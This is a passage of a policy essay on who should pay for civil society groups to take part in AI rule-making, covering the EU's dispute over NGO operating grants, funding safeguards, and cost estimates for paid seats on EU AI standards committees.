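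The EU's environment programme, LIFE, gives some campaign groups operating grants, which cover staff, rent and general work. Each grant agreement includes a plan of what the group will do with the money. Some plans included meetings with members of the European Parliament, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, was paying groups to lobby the EU's legislature. In May 2024 the Commission issued guidance ruling out contracts that oblige a group to lobby EU institutions.

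The matter became a scandal in January 2025. According to Brussels Signal's *European Court of Auditors slams EU over lack of transparency* (2025), media reports alleged that the Commission, under its former vice-president Frans Timmermans, had paid green groups to covertly influence members of parliament. The budget commissioner, Piotr Serafin, told Parliament that month that some departments had acted inappropriately by signing agreements that obliged groups to lobby MEPs, but he did not accept that the Commission had run a secret scheme.

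The European Court of Auditors' *Transparency of EU funding granted to NGOs* (2025) followed in April. The EU and its member states had committed €7.4 billion to non-governmental organisations (NGOs) from 2021 to 2023 under the policies the auditors examined. Only about €0.3 billion of this was for operating grants, so the total is a poor guide to how much lobbying the EU funds. In a sample of 90 NGOs, the auditors found two LIFE operating grants that included advocacy the Commission had not disclosed. No law required the Commission to disclose it, but the auditors thought such a sensitive use of EU money called for more openness.

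The auditors were more critical of the Commission's records. The Commission largely let applicants classify themselves as NGOs, and its database included a research institute whose highest governing body consisted entirely of government representatives. Thirty of more than 4,400 NGOs received over 40 percent of the money the Commission gave out directly between 2014 and 2023. Euronews' *European Commission slammed for 'opaque' funding of NGOs* (2025) quotes the lead auditor, Laima Andrikienė, as saying that her team found no NGOs breaching EU values, though the sample was small.

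*Setting the record straight* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2025), a reply from Transparency International's Brussels office, argues that most of the criticisms would apply equally to companies and consultancies that get EU money. That is fair about record-keeping but less convincing about operating grants, since the EU doesn't pay an ordinary company's running costs.

According to CIVICUS Lens' *EU*, centre-right and far-right members of the European Parliament voted in June 2025 to set up a working group to examine the Commission's grants. The group reviewed 119 contracts with NGOs and consultants and flagged 63 for "reputational risk". Caccioppoli's *Fondi Ue alle Ong, 41 milioni sotto esame* (2026) puts the amount under scrutiny at €41 million.

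The two sides describe the final report, from November 2026, very differently. Mulder (2026), writing in *EU Friday*, a newsletter for a Brussels public affairs firm, says it found no wrongdoing, no financial misconduct, no influence on legislation and no proof that the Commission had required anyone to lobby Parliament. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) welcomed the report under the headline *No more parallel lobbying at taxpayers' expense* (EPP Group, 2026). Dirk Gotink of the EPP, who co-wrote the report, had said in February that the aim was not to show that anything was illegal but to establish "whether politically it is undesirable".

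Mulder's summary is hard to reconcile with Serafin's admission. The disagreement may be over what "required" means. If a group writes meetings with politicians into its own plan and the plan becomes part of a contract, the group chose the lobbying but then had to carry it out. Mulder also emphasises that an executive agency, not the Commission, paid for activists' court cases against German coal plants, but this is a weak defence because the Commission sets up these agencies to run its programmes.

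As of early December 2026, the basic rule still comes from guidance issued in May 2024. A group may lobby while it holds an operating grant, but its contract should not require it to lobby EU institutions. The auditors didn't check whether officials follow this guidance. From 2028, the EU must list the recipients of its funding on a single website, including those that member states pay on its behalf.

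The working group's report can't change the law by itself, but conservative members want new rules. *Last week, the EPP did it again* (Giufrè, 2026) lists NGOs among three subjects on which the EPP sided with far-right groups within three days in late November. Katzemich (2026), in *Defunding*, sees a campaign by conservatives, the far right and corporate lobbies to weaken civil society. She works for LobbyControl, so she isn't a neutral observer. According to the European Civic Forum's *New report documents continued decline in civic freedoms across Europe* (2026), attacks on NGO funding are growing in national parliaments too.

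Defenders of the grants also make a legal argument. The interview in CIVICUS Lens points to Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union, which requires a dialogue with civil society, and presents funding as a way to carry it out. Civil Society Europe's *Statement on EU Funding Gaps for Civil Society Organisations* (2026) links access to funding with the right of association. But the duty to hold a dialogue doesn't obviously require lawmakers to fund the groups involved, and they could probably cut the grants without breaking the treaty.

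The case partly supports Snowdon, because officials did sign contracts under which friendly groups would lobby another institution. It also supports his warning that funded groups are vulnerable when power changes hands. But the pressure came from politicians who disliked the groups' views, and the groups became less secure because they had spoken up. Any group that takes public money to work on the AI Act could face the same treatment from the next majority.

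### Who pays if the state doesn't?

The Institute of Economic Affairs, which published *Sock Puppets*, has taken money from tobacco companies, and the paper's examples include publicly funded anti-smoking groups. Groups without public money depend on other funders, though the institute's tobacco funding doesn't refute Snowdon's argument.

In Europe, the alternative to public money is usually foundation funding. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) surveyed the organisations the Fund supports. They named 41 philanthropic funders but relied heavily on three (the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate), especially for core costs. Several worried that these foundations were rethinking their strategies. Within months, Open Society announced that it would end much of its work inside the EU.

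Foundations can make groups cautious too. The European AI Fund had to keep the survey answers confidential because grantees feared that talking openly about fundraising would hurt their chances of a grant. Some funders accept applications only by invitation. Foundations also influence what groups work on. *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?*, an earlier review for the fund, advised it to concentrate on five areas, including investigations and AI in the public sector. All five are sensible, but a group mainly concerned with technical standards might have had to seek funding elsewhere.

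Political hostility can deter private donors as well as governments. In *Bridging the Tech Funding Gap*, a paper from the foundation fund Civitates, a manager at the fund suggests that American anger at Europe's technology laws may discourage funders. Few European foundations support this work, so losing one matters a great deal.

Groups that work on catastrophic AI risks often depend on donors linked to effective altruism. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic. It financed the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices. Politico reported in 2023 that critics thought the fellows were shifting lawmakers' attention from present dangers to distant ones. The offices wanted the help and could choose whom to take. Still, the arrangement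 closely resembles the one Snowdon objected to, except that the money comes from a billionaire, whom voters can't remove, instead of a ministry.

Only one of the European groups in the 2023 survey reported accepting corporate donations. In the United States, the OpenAI Foundation announced $40.5 million in December 2025 for 208 non-profits, about $195,000 each, with no restrictions on how they spent it. Many were community organisations with no role in AI regulation. A grant without conditions leaves a group free to criticise the donor, but a group that hopes for a second grant has a reason not to.

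Research on other industries suggests that this worry is justified. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), the economists Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and colleagues compared donations from large American companies' foundations with comments on proposed federal rules. Soon after a donation, a non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rule as the donor, and its comments resembled the donor's more closely. Companies may partly have been funding groups that already agreed with them. Even so, officials reading the two comments would have thought they came from independent sources. The paper provides more direct evidence of influence than any of the studies of government grants, because it examines what the groups wrote.

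Political donations are a worse way to fund independent advice than public money. Anthropic and the president of OpenAI have given money to election groups that support positions the donors already hold, and those groups have little reason to depart from those positions.

### Which safeguards have been tried?

Some funders let a board at arm's length from the government choose which groups to fund. This approach has the longest record, mainly through Michigan's board for utility cases, but nobody has measured whether the board's grantees criticise the state more freely than groups that officials fund directly. The board also has to be independent in practice. An executive agency handed out some of the disputed EU money, and critics still blamed the Commission. A board would be more credible if several bodies nominated its members and they served terms longer than a parliament's.

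Multi-year grants should let a group annoy its funder without losing its income the next year. The European AI & Society Fund's grantees most wanted multi-year grants that cover core costs. The Good Lobby's *Europe's civic space is shrinking faster than ever* describes a survey in which almost half the organisations reported unexpected cuts or freezes. But a long contract protects a group only if the government honours it. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, cites the freeze on federal grants in January 2025 as proof of how exposed some groups are. Snowdon would add that long grants force a new government to fund its predecessor's allies. Staggering the grants so that a fifth expire each year would give a new government some say over who is funded without letting it cut off everyone at once.

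There is only weak evidence for any particular cap on the share of income a group can get from one source. Some studies find less advocacy among groups that get at least half their money from government, but data from the EU's lobbying register show no clear break at that point. A cap also favours groups that are already rich. With a 50 percent limit, a group that raises €1 million elsewhere could receive another €1 million in public money, while a disability group that raises €60,000 could receive only €60,000. New and poor groups would need an exemption.

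Snowdon (2014), in *The Sock Doctrine*, proposed a stricter version, based on a rule in Queensland, Australia. Groups that got most of their income from the state would be barred from political campaigning. If applied to participation funding, this could stop the groups that most need the money from campaigning. ANEC, the consumer body on the EU's AI standards committee, might have to stop asking lawmakers for changes, for example.

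Publishing contracts is cheap, and the EU dispute shows what can happen without it. If the Commission had put every work plan online, anyone could have seen which groups had promised to meet politicians, and there would have been no secret to reveal. Most groups could accept this. Over 90 percent of the NGOs that answered the auditors' survey did not find existing transparency rules excessive, and those that did were mostly small. Snowdon also wants funded groups to answer freedom of information requests as government agencies must. That goes further than necessary, since an AI company could use such requests to read a group's legal strategy.

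The last safeguard is to forbid the funder from dictating positions. The EU's 2024 guidance partly does this, but applicants can still guess what officials want to hear and write it into their plans. A contract could also bar the funder from cutting a grant because of what the group says. A group that lost its money after criticising the funder would then at least have grounds to go to court.

In 2015 Britain's local government department became the first to add a ban on using grants for lobbying to its grant agreements. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *IEA welcomes move to prevent state-funded lobbying* calls this an "anti-sock puppet clause". In February 2016 the government announced a similar rule for all departments. Tobacco Tactics' *Preventing the Government-Funded Charity Sector Lobbying Government* records objections from charities, from academics who feared that the rule would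 cover their research, and from Sarah Wollaston, the Conservative chair of Parliament's health committee, who thought the balance already favoured industry. In Civil Society's *Sock puppets*, a critic who had read Snowdon's paper called it "a muddled polemic" and noted that the Cabinet Office had refused to give any example of the abuse it wanted to stop. The government paused the clause that spring and later replaced it with narrower grant standards.

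A ban on lobbying can make sense for a grant to run a hostel or study AI models, and the Alignment Project has such a ban. But it would defeat the purpose of participation funding, which is to help groups influence rules. A better condition would require the group to take part in a named proceeding, such as the consultation on a draft standard, and publish its submission, whatever position it takes.

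## How could taking part in AI rule-making be paid for?

Many organisations want more money for civil society groups that work on AI rules, but few say who should pay, which groups should qualify and what the money should buy. The most precise proposals concern EU technical standards, where the EU already pays for some of the work.

### What have people proposed in Europe?

In 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, Galvagna suggested widening the EU grants that go to one organisation each for consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. New categories could cover every right or policy area the Act affects, such as privacy, fair elections or education. To qualify, an organisation needs mandates from groups in at least two-thirds of member states, or 18 of 27. None of the groups at Galvagna's workshop met this condition. The Commission alone can relax it for the existing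 categories, but lawmakers would have to amend the regulation to add new categories.

Galvagna also wanted StandICT, the EU programme that pays individual experts for their time and travel, to support more people who know about fundamental rights. At the time, its website implied that it funded only work on international standards, although it could also fund work on European ones. Grants to individuals can support specialists whom no large organisation employs, but those specialists don't speak for anyone else.

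The paper's other idea was a permanent hub that the Commission would create or fund. Its staff would follow drafts from start to finish, train newcomers, explain the technical parts and pass on the views of groups that can't attend. Most of the outside groups that Galvagna surveyed were certain they couldn't spare the time to take part themselves, so a hub might help more of them than individual seats would.

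The European AI & Society Fund's *Closing the expertise gap*, published with Civitates' *February 2026 newsletter*, focuses more on enforcement. It argues that EU technology laws rely on civil society groups to investigate products, but that too few groups have the skills. It proposes long-term funding from the EU's next multi-year budget and from national governments, plus a share of the fees and fines that online platforms pay under the Digital Services Act. The next multi-year budget starts in 2028, just after the AI Act's first high-risk duties begin.

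The fees and fines would be hard to redirect. The largest platforms pay a yearly fee of up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income, but the law ties the total to what the Commission spends on supervising them. Giving some of the fee money to outside groups would probably require amending the law. Fines normally go into the general EU budget and reduce what member states have to contribute, so governments would have to contribute more if the fines went elsewhere.

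Other proposals are less specific. DFRLab (2026), part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, and the Global Disinformation Index (2026), which assesses the risk of disinformation on websites, both want the EU to replace short project grants with long-term funding for organisations. Renaissance Numérique called for dedicated funds but did not say who should pay, how much they should pay or who should qualify.

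### Would a global AI fund pay for participation?

The United Nations (UN) has discussed a global AI fund since 2024, but mainly to help poorer countries use the technology. GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* describes the original proposal, which would collect money from governments and private donors. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set a target of $3 billion, which he called less than 1 percent of one tech company's annual revenue, according to UN News (2026). In July he said he would soon present recommendations, as Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported.

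The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) lists the needs as computing power, data, AI models, skills, national strategies and international cooperation. Governments are supposed to consult civil society when they write their strategies, but the list doesn't include paying groups to respond.

Some civil society groups at the UN have asked for funding to take part. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the Latin American digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales (2026) published a letter asking for help with travel and internet access. Afterwards, five coalitions called for "direct funding for affected groups to participate in oversight" in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The coalitions didn't say who should pay, how much, or how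 to decide which groups are affected. The Global Network Initiative's *Participation Doesn't End When the Room Closes* calls for continuing support between meetings, including funding for organisations with fewer resources.

### Which schemes already exist?

Britain's National Lottery Community Fund is a public body that distributes money from lottery ticket sales. Its *£3m to help communities shape the future of AI* announces a pilot network of 50 community organisations that will report how AI affects people locally. For example, a charity that helps people claim benefits could warn the rest of the network when it notices an algorithm making wrong decisions. The programme will also pay for communities and technologists to design AI tools together.

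UK Community Foundations' *Community-Powered AI* puts the programme's budget at £3.1 million over two years and says the programme is still being set up, with work due to begin in late 2026. The funder had expected to award the first grants in the autumn. According to CAST's *Community Powered AI*, more than £2 million will go to 50 grassroots organisations. An equal split of £2 million would give each £40,000, or £20,000 a year, which might pay for someone to work on this one or two days a week.

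This isn't quite participation funding, because the organisations don't have to help make or apply any rule. In the funder's example, a charity warns other charities, not a regulator. But a charity that has recorded 50 wrong decisions has much better evidence for a complaint than one that has heard a few stories, so a small extra grant for legal help could make the network useful in enforcement.

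The Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation funded mostly by public money, paid for travel and up to three nights in Geneva so that experts from poorer countries could attend the UN Dialogue (CADE, *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance*). Opportunities for Youth's *Global Majority AI Fellowship 2026 in Geneva, Switzerland* (2026) says applicants had to live in a country that receives development aid and also apply for the UN's own participation support. Travel grants are cheap and easy to check, but they suit a two-day meeting much better than work on a standard that takes years to write.

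Private foundations still help pay for ANEC's work on AI standards, through a two-year grant of €118,800 from the European AI & Society Fund. The fund's *Supporting Technical Expertise to Protect Digital Rights* acknowledges that the results of standards work are often hard to see, which makes the work less attractive to donors. That is a reason to fund it publicly.

### What does each design give up?

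Paying participants after the work is done works poorly for AI standards, because the committee's comments are confidential and the work takes years. Paying in advance may fund someone who attends every meeting and contributes nothing. A funder could pay every three months and withhold the last tenth of the money until the funded group publishes an account of what it asked the committee for.

Paying for a single proceeding makes it easier to check how a group used the money, but it also ties the group's expert to that proceeding. When the Commission proposed changing the AI Act in 2025, a group with money only for a standard on bias couldn't have moved its expert to the new proposal. Core funding allows this, but taxpayers know less about what they are paying for, and core grants caused the dispute over environmental groups. A grant also comes too late if it begins when a draft becomes controversial.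 Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented trade unions in the AI standards committee, told Galvagna that experts have to contribute early to be influential later.

Paperwork can be a problem with either kind of grant. Renaissance Numérique cites a finding by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law that many groups see private funding as their only option because the Commission offers too little money and attaches burdensome requirements to it.

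Taxes, levies and fines have much the same drawbacks here as for safety research, though companies may press harder for influence over a levy that pays their critics. One large fine could finance a permanent fund. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X in December 2025, was €120 million. If an independent trust invested that much and earned 3 percent a year above inflation, it could spend €3.6 million a year indefinitely. The trust would have to wait for any appeals to end, since a court might order the money returned.

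A government could also create a public advocate's office for people affected by AI, as most American states have done for utility customers. The office could have permanent staff and legal powers that charities lack. It could build on the AI Act, which already gives equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights access to companies' documents about high-risk systems. But it would struggle to represent both workers and consumers when they disagree. It might also be slow to criticise the government's own uses of AI, like the one at issue in the Dutch benefits scandal.

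Some people would rather ask ordinary citizens than organised groups. In 2024 Belgium invited 16,000 randomly selected people to discuss AI and chose 60 of them, aiming for a mix of ages, genders and levels of education. They met over three weekends and agreed on nine messages, on subjects including jobs and monopolies. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes connecting such discussions to international negotiations. A panel could give a good answer to a question of value, such as how much a hiring system's results may differ between men and women. But it couldn't follow hundreds of comments on a draft standard for three years, so it would be more useful as a supplement to paid experts than as a replacement.

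Somebody also has to decide which groups are eligible. The EU's two-thirds rule is easy to apply and keeps out organisations that exist only on paper, but it also excludes small groups that know a great deal about one kind of harm. A board could instead judge each group's knowledge and the interests it represents, but this would lead to more disputes. The regulator would be a bad choice to decide eligibility. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on the EU's platform law, warns that officials may not listen to groups whose concerns don't match their own priorities. If officials also decided who was eligible, they could easily exclude those groups.

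### What would 40 seats cost?

Suppose the EU paid a half-time expert to follow one AI standard or code of practice for three years. If a full-time expert costs €100,000 a year, including taxes and office costs, a half-time one costs €50,000. Adding €6,000 a year for travel and €4,000 for outside research brings the total to €60,000 a year, or €180,000 over three years. ANEC gets about the same yearly amount, €59,400, for its AI standards work.

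A half-time expert may be more or less than the work requires. Saint-Aubin estimated that meetings, comments and reading for one standard take two to ten hours a month. Ten hours a month comes to 360 hours over three years, or 15 percent of the roughly 2,400 hours that a half-time expert would work. The rest would be for consulting members, gathering evidence and persuading national standards bodies. But another union representative, who was following several standards, said that attending the meetings and collecting her members' views was a full-time job.

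The Commission originally asked for standards on ten subjects. If the EU paid for four seats per subject, perhaps for consumers, workers, disabled people and victims of discrimination, the 40 seats would cost €2.4 million a year, or €2.64 million if running the scheme added 10 percent. Including those running costs, the total over three years would be about €7.9 million. New AI standards can take closer to five years, which would raise the total to €13.2 million.

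A levy on the EU revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could raise this money. The four companies reported revenues of about $350 billion, $638 billion, $165 billion and $245 billion respectively for their 2024 financial years, or $1.4 trillion together. If a fifth of this, $280 billion, came from the EU, and a euro is worth $1.15, the levy would be about $11 on every $1 million of EU revenue. Most of that revenue has little to do with selling AI, so the last column of the table shows a levy on AI sales alone, assuming they come to $10 billion a year in the EU.

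| Assumptions | Cost per year | Levy per $1 million of the four companies' EU revenue | Levy per $1 million of EU AI sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seats, ten hours a month each | €0.8 million | $3 | $90 |
| 40 seats, half-time | €2.6 million | $11 | $300 |
| 40 seats, full-time | €4.8 million | $20 | $560 |
| 40 seats, half-time, with experts who cost €250,000 a year full-time | €5.9 million | $24 | $680 |
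| 100 seats, full-time, with the same expensive experts | €28.6 million | $117 | $3,300 |

The most expensive version costs 37 times as much as the cheapest, but it would take only a third of 1 percent of AI sales. It would also cost less than a fifth of the €151 million a year that the tech industry spends lobbying the EU. The half-time version would cost each EU resident about half a cent a year.

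A new levy may not be worth setting up for such a small amount. Officials would have to decide which companies must pay and check their figures. A charge on four American companies could also provoke the US government, which in 2025 threatened tariffs against countries with digital taxes. Paying from the general budget would be simpler. A levy makes more sense if it also pays for something larger, such as safety research, or if governments want to protect the money from yearly budget disputes.

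Recruiting enough people would be harder than funding them. Corporate Europe Observatory identified only 13 people from civil society on the AI standards committee, so 40 seats would require about three times as many. Saint-Aubin thought unions would lack experts even with more funding, because few of their members see standards as a priority. It would be sensible to start with 10 or 15 seats and spend some of the money on training.

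### Would it slow the rules down?

David Filip, who led an international working group on trustworthy AI, said that having more participants slows agreement. He told Galvagna that the benefits were worth the time, partly because people who have had their say are less likely to object later. This is one person's opinion, but leaving people out can also cause delays. Representatives of five large lift manufacturers did most of the work on a European standard for lifts. They chose a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for people with poor sight, and the Commission refused to cite the standard.

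Delay can also hurt the people the groups represent. Late AI standards were one reason lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so a group that holds up a standard on bias might leave job applicants unprotected for longer. Paying experts to take part from the first draft, when changes are easier to make, should reduce this risk. The funder could also ask groups with similar views to send joint comments.

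### Would it create another set of professional lobbyists?

Participation would have to be paid for to some extent, because volunteers can rarely attend enough meetings. Civil society representatives told Galvagna that they needed to attend nearly every meeting to be taken seriously. Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress said that an inexperienced representative who misses even one may no longer understand the proposal under discussion.

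Professionals don't all need the same background, though. Ansgar Koene chaired a group writing a standard on algorithmic bias for an international engineers' association. Members who weren't computer scientists gave the group the idea of adding sections on cultural differences and on how different countries' laws treat bias. Giving every seat to established digital rights groups in Brussels would miss many such people. The scheme could instead reserve ten of the 40 seats for organisations that had never held one, and require every expert to consult the people they speak for.

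### What if nobody listens?

Paid experts may still have little influence. ANEC's Chiara Giovannini recalled that six years of work on one standard changed a single line, and Saint-Aubin found his union's suggestions in one footnote of a 60-page document. But Filip said that even company experts are lucky to see one to three lines of their own in the final text. The number of lines is also a poor measure of influence, since one line can set the maximum temperature of an oven door. ANEC used evidence from hospital burns specialists to try to change such a temperature limit for household appliances. The industry's representatives kept to existing practice, which Giovannini attributed to the cost of safer materials.

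Money buys even less influence where there is no binding text. The UN Dialogue had more than 4,200 participants and ended without a negotiated document, according to the human rights group ICAAD. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* criticises the Dialogue for lacking the authority to turn discussion into action. A trip to Geneva may help a small organisation meet officials and find allies, but a funder that wants to change rules should spend most of its money on work on standards, guidelines and enforcement.

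Renaissance Numérique wants institutions to be required to respond to contributions, which would help groups with or without funding. Replying to the roughly 400 requests on the risk management draft, at 15 minutes each, would cost about €6,250 at the rates used above. The committee could still reject every request, but a group could use a bad written answer to persuade Parliament or a government to object to the standard.

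Giovannini thinks policymakers should either pay properly for civil society to take part or stop using standards to carry out public policy. The EU could easily afford to pay. If it stopped relying on standards, the Commission would have to write the detailed rules itself, and civil society groups would still need experts to comment on them.
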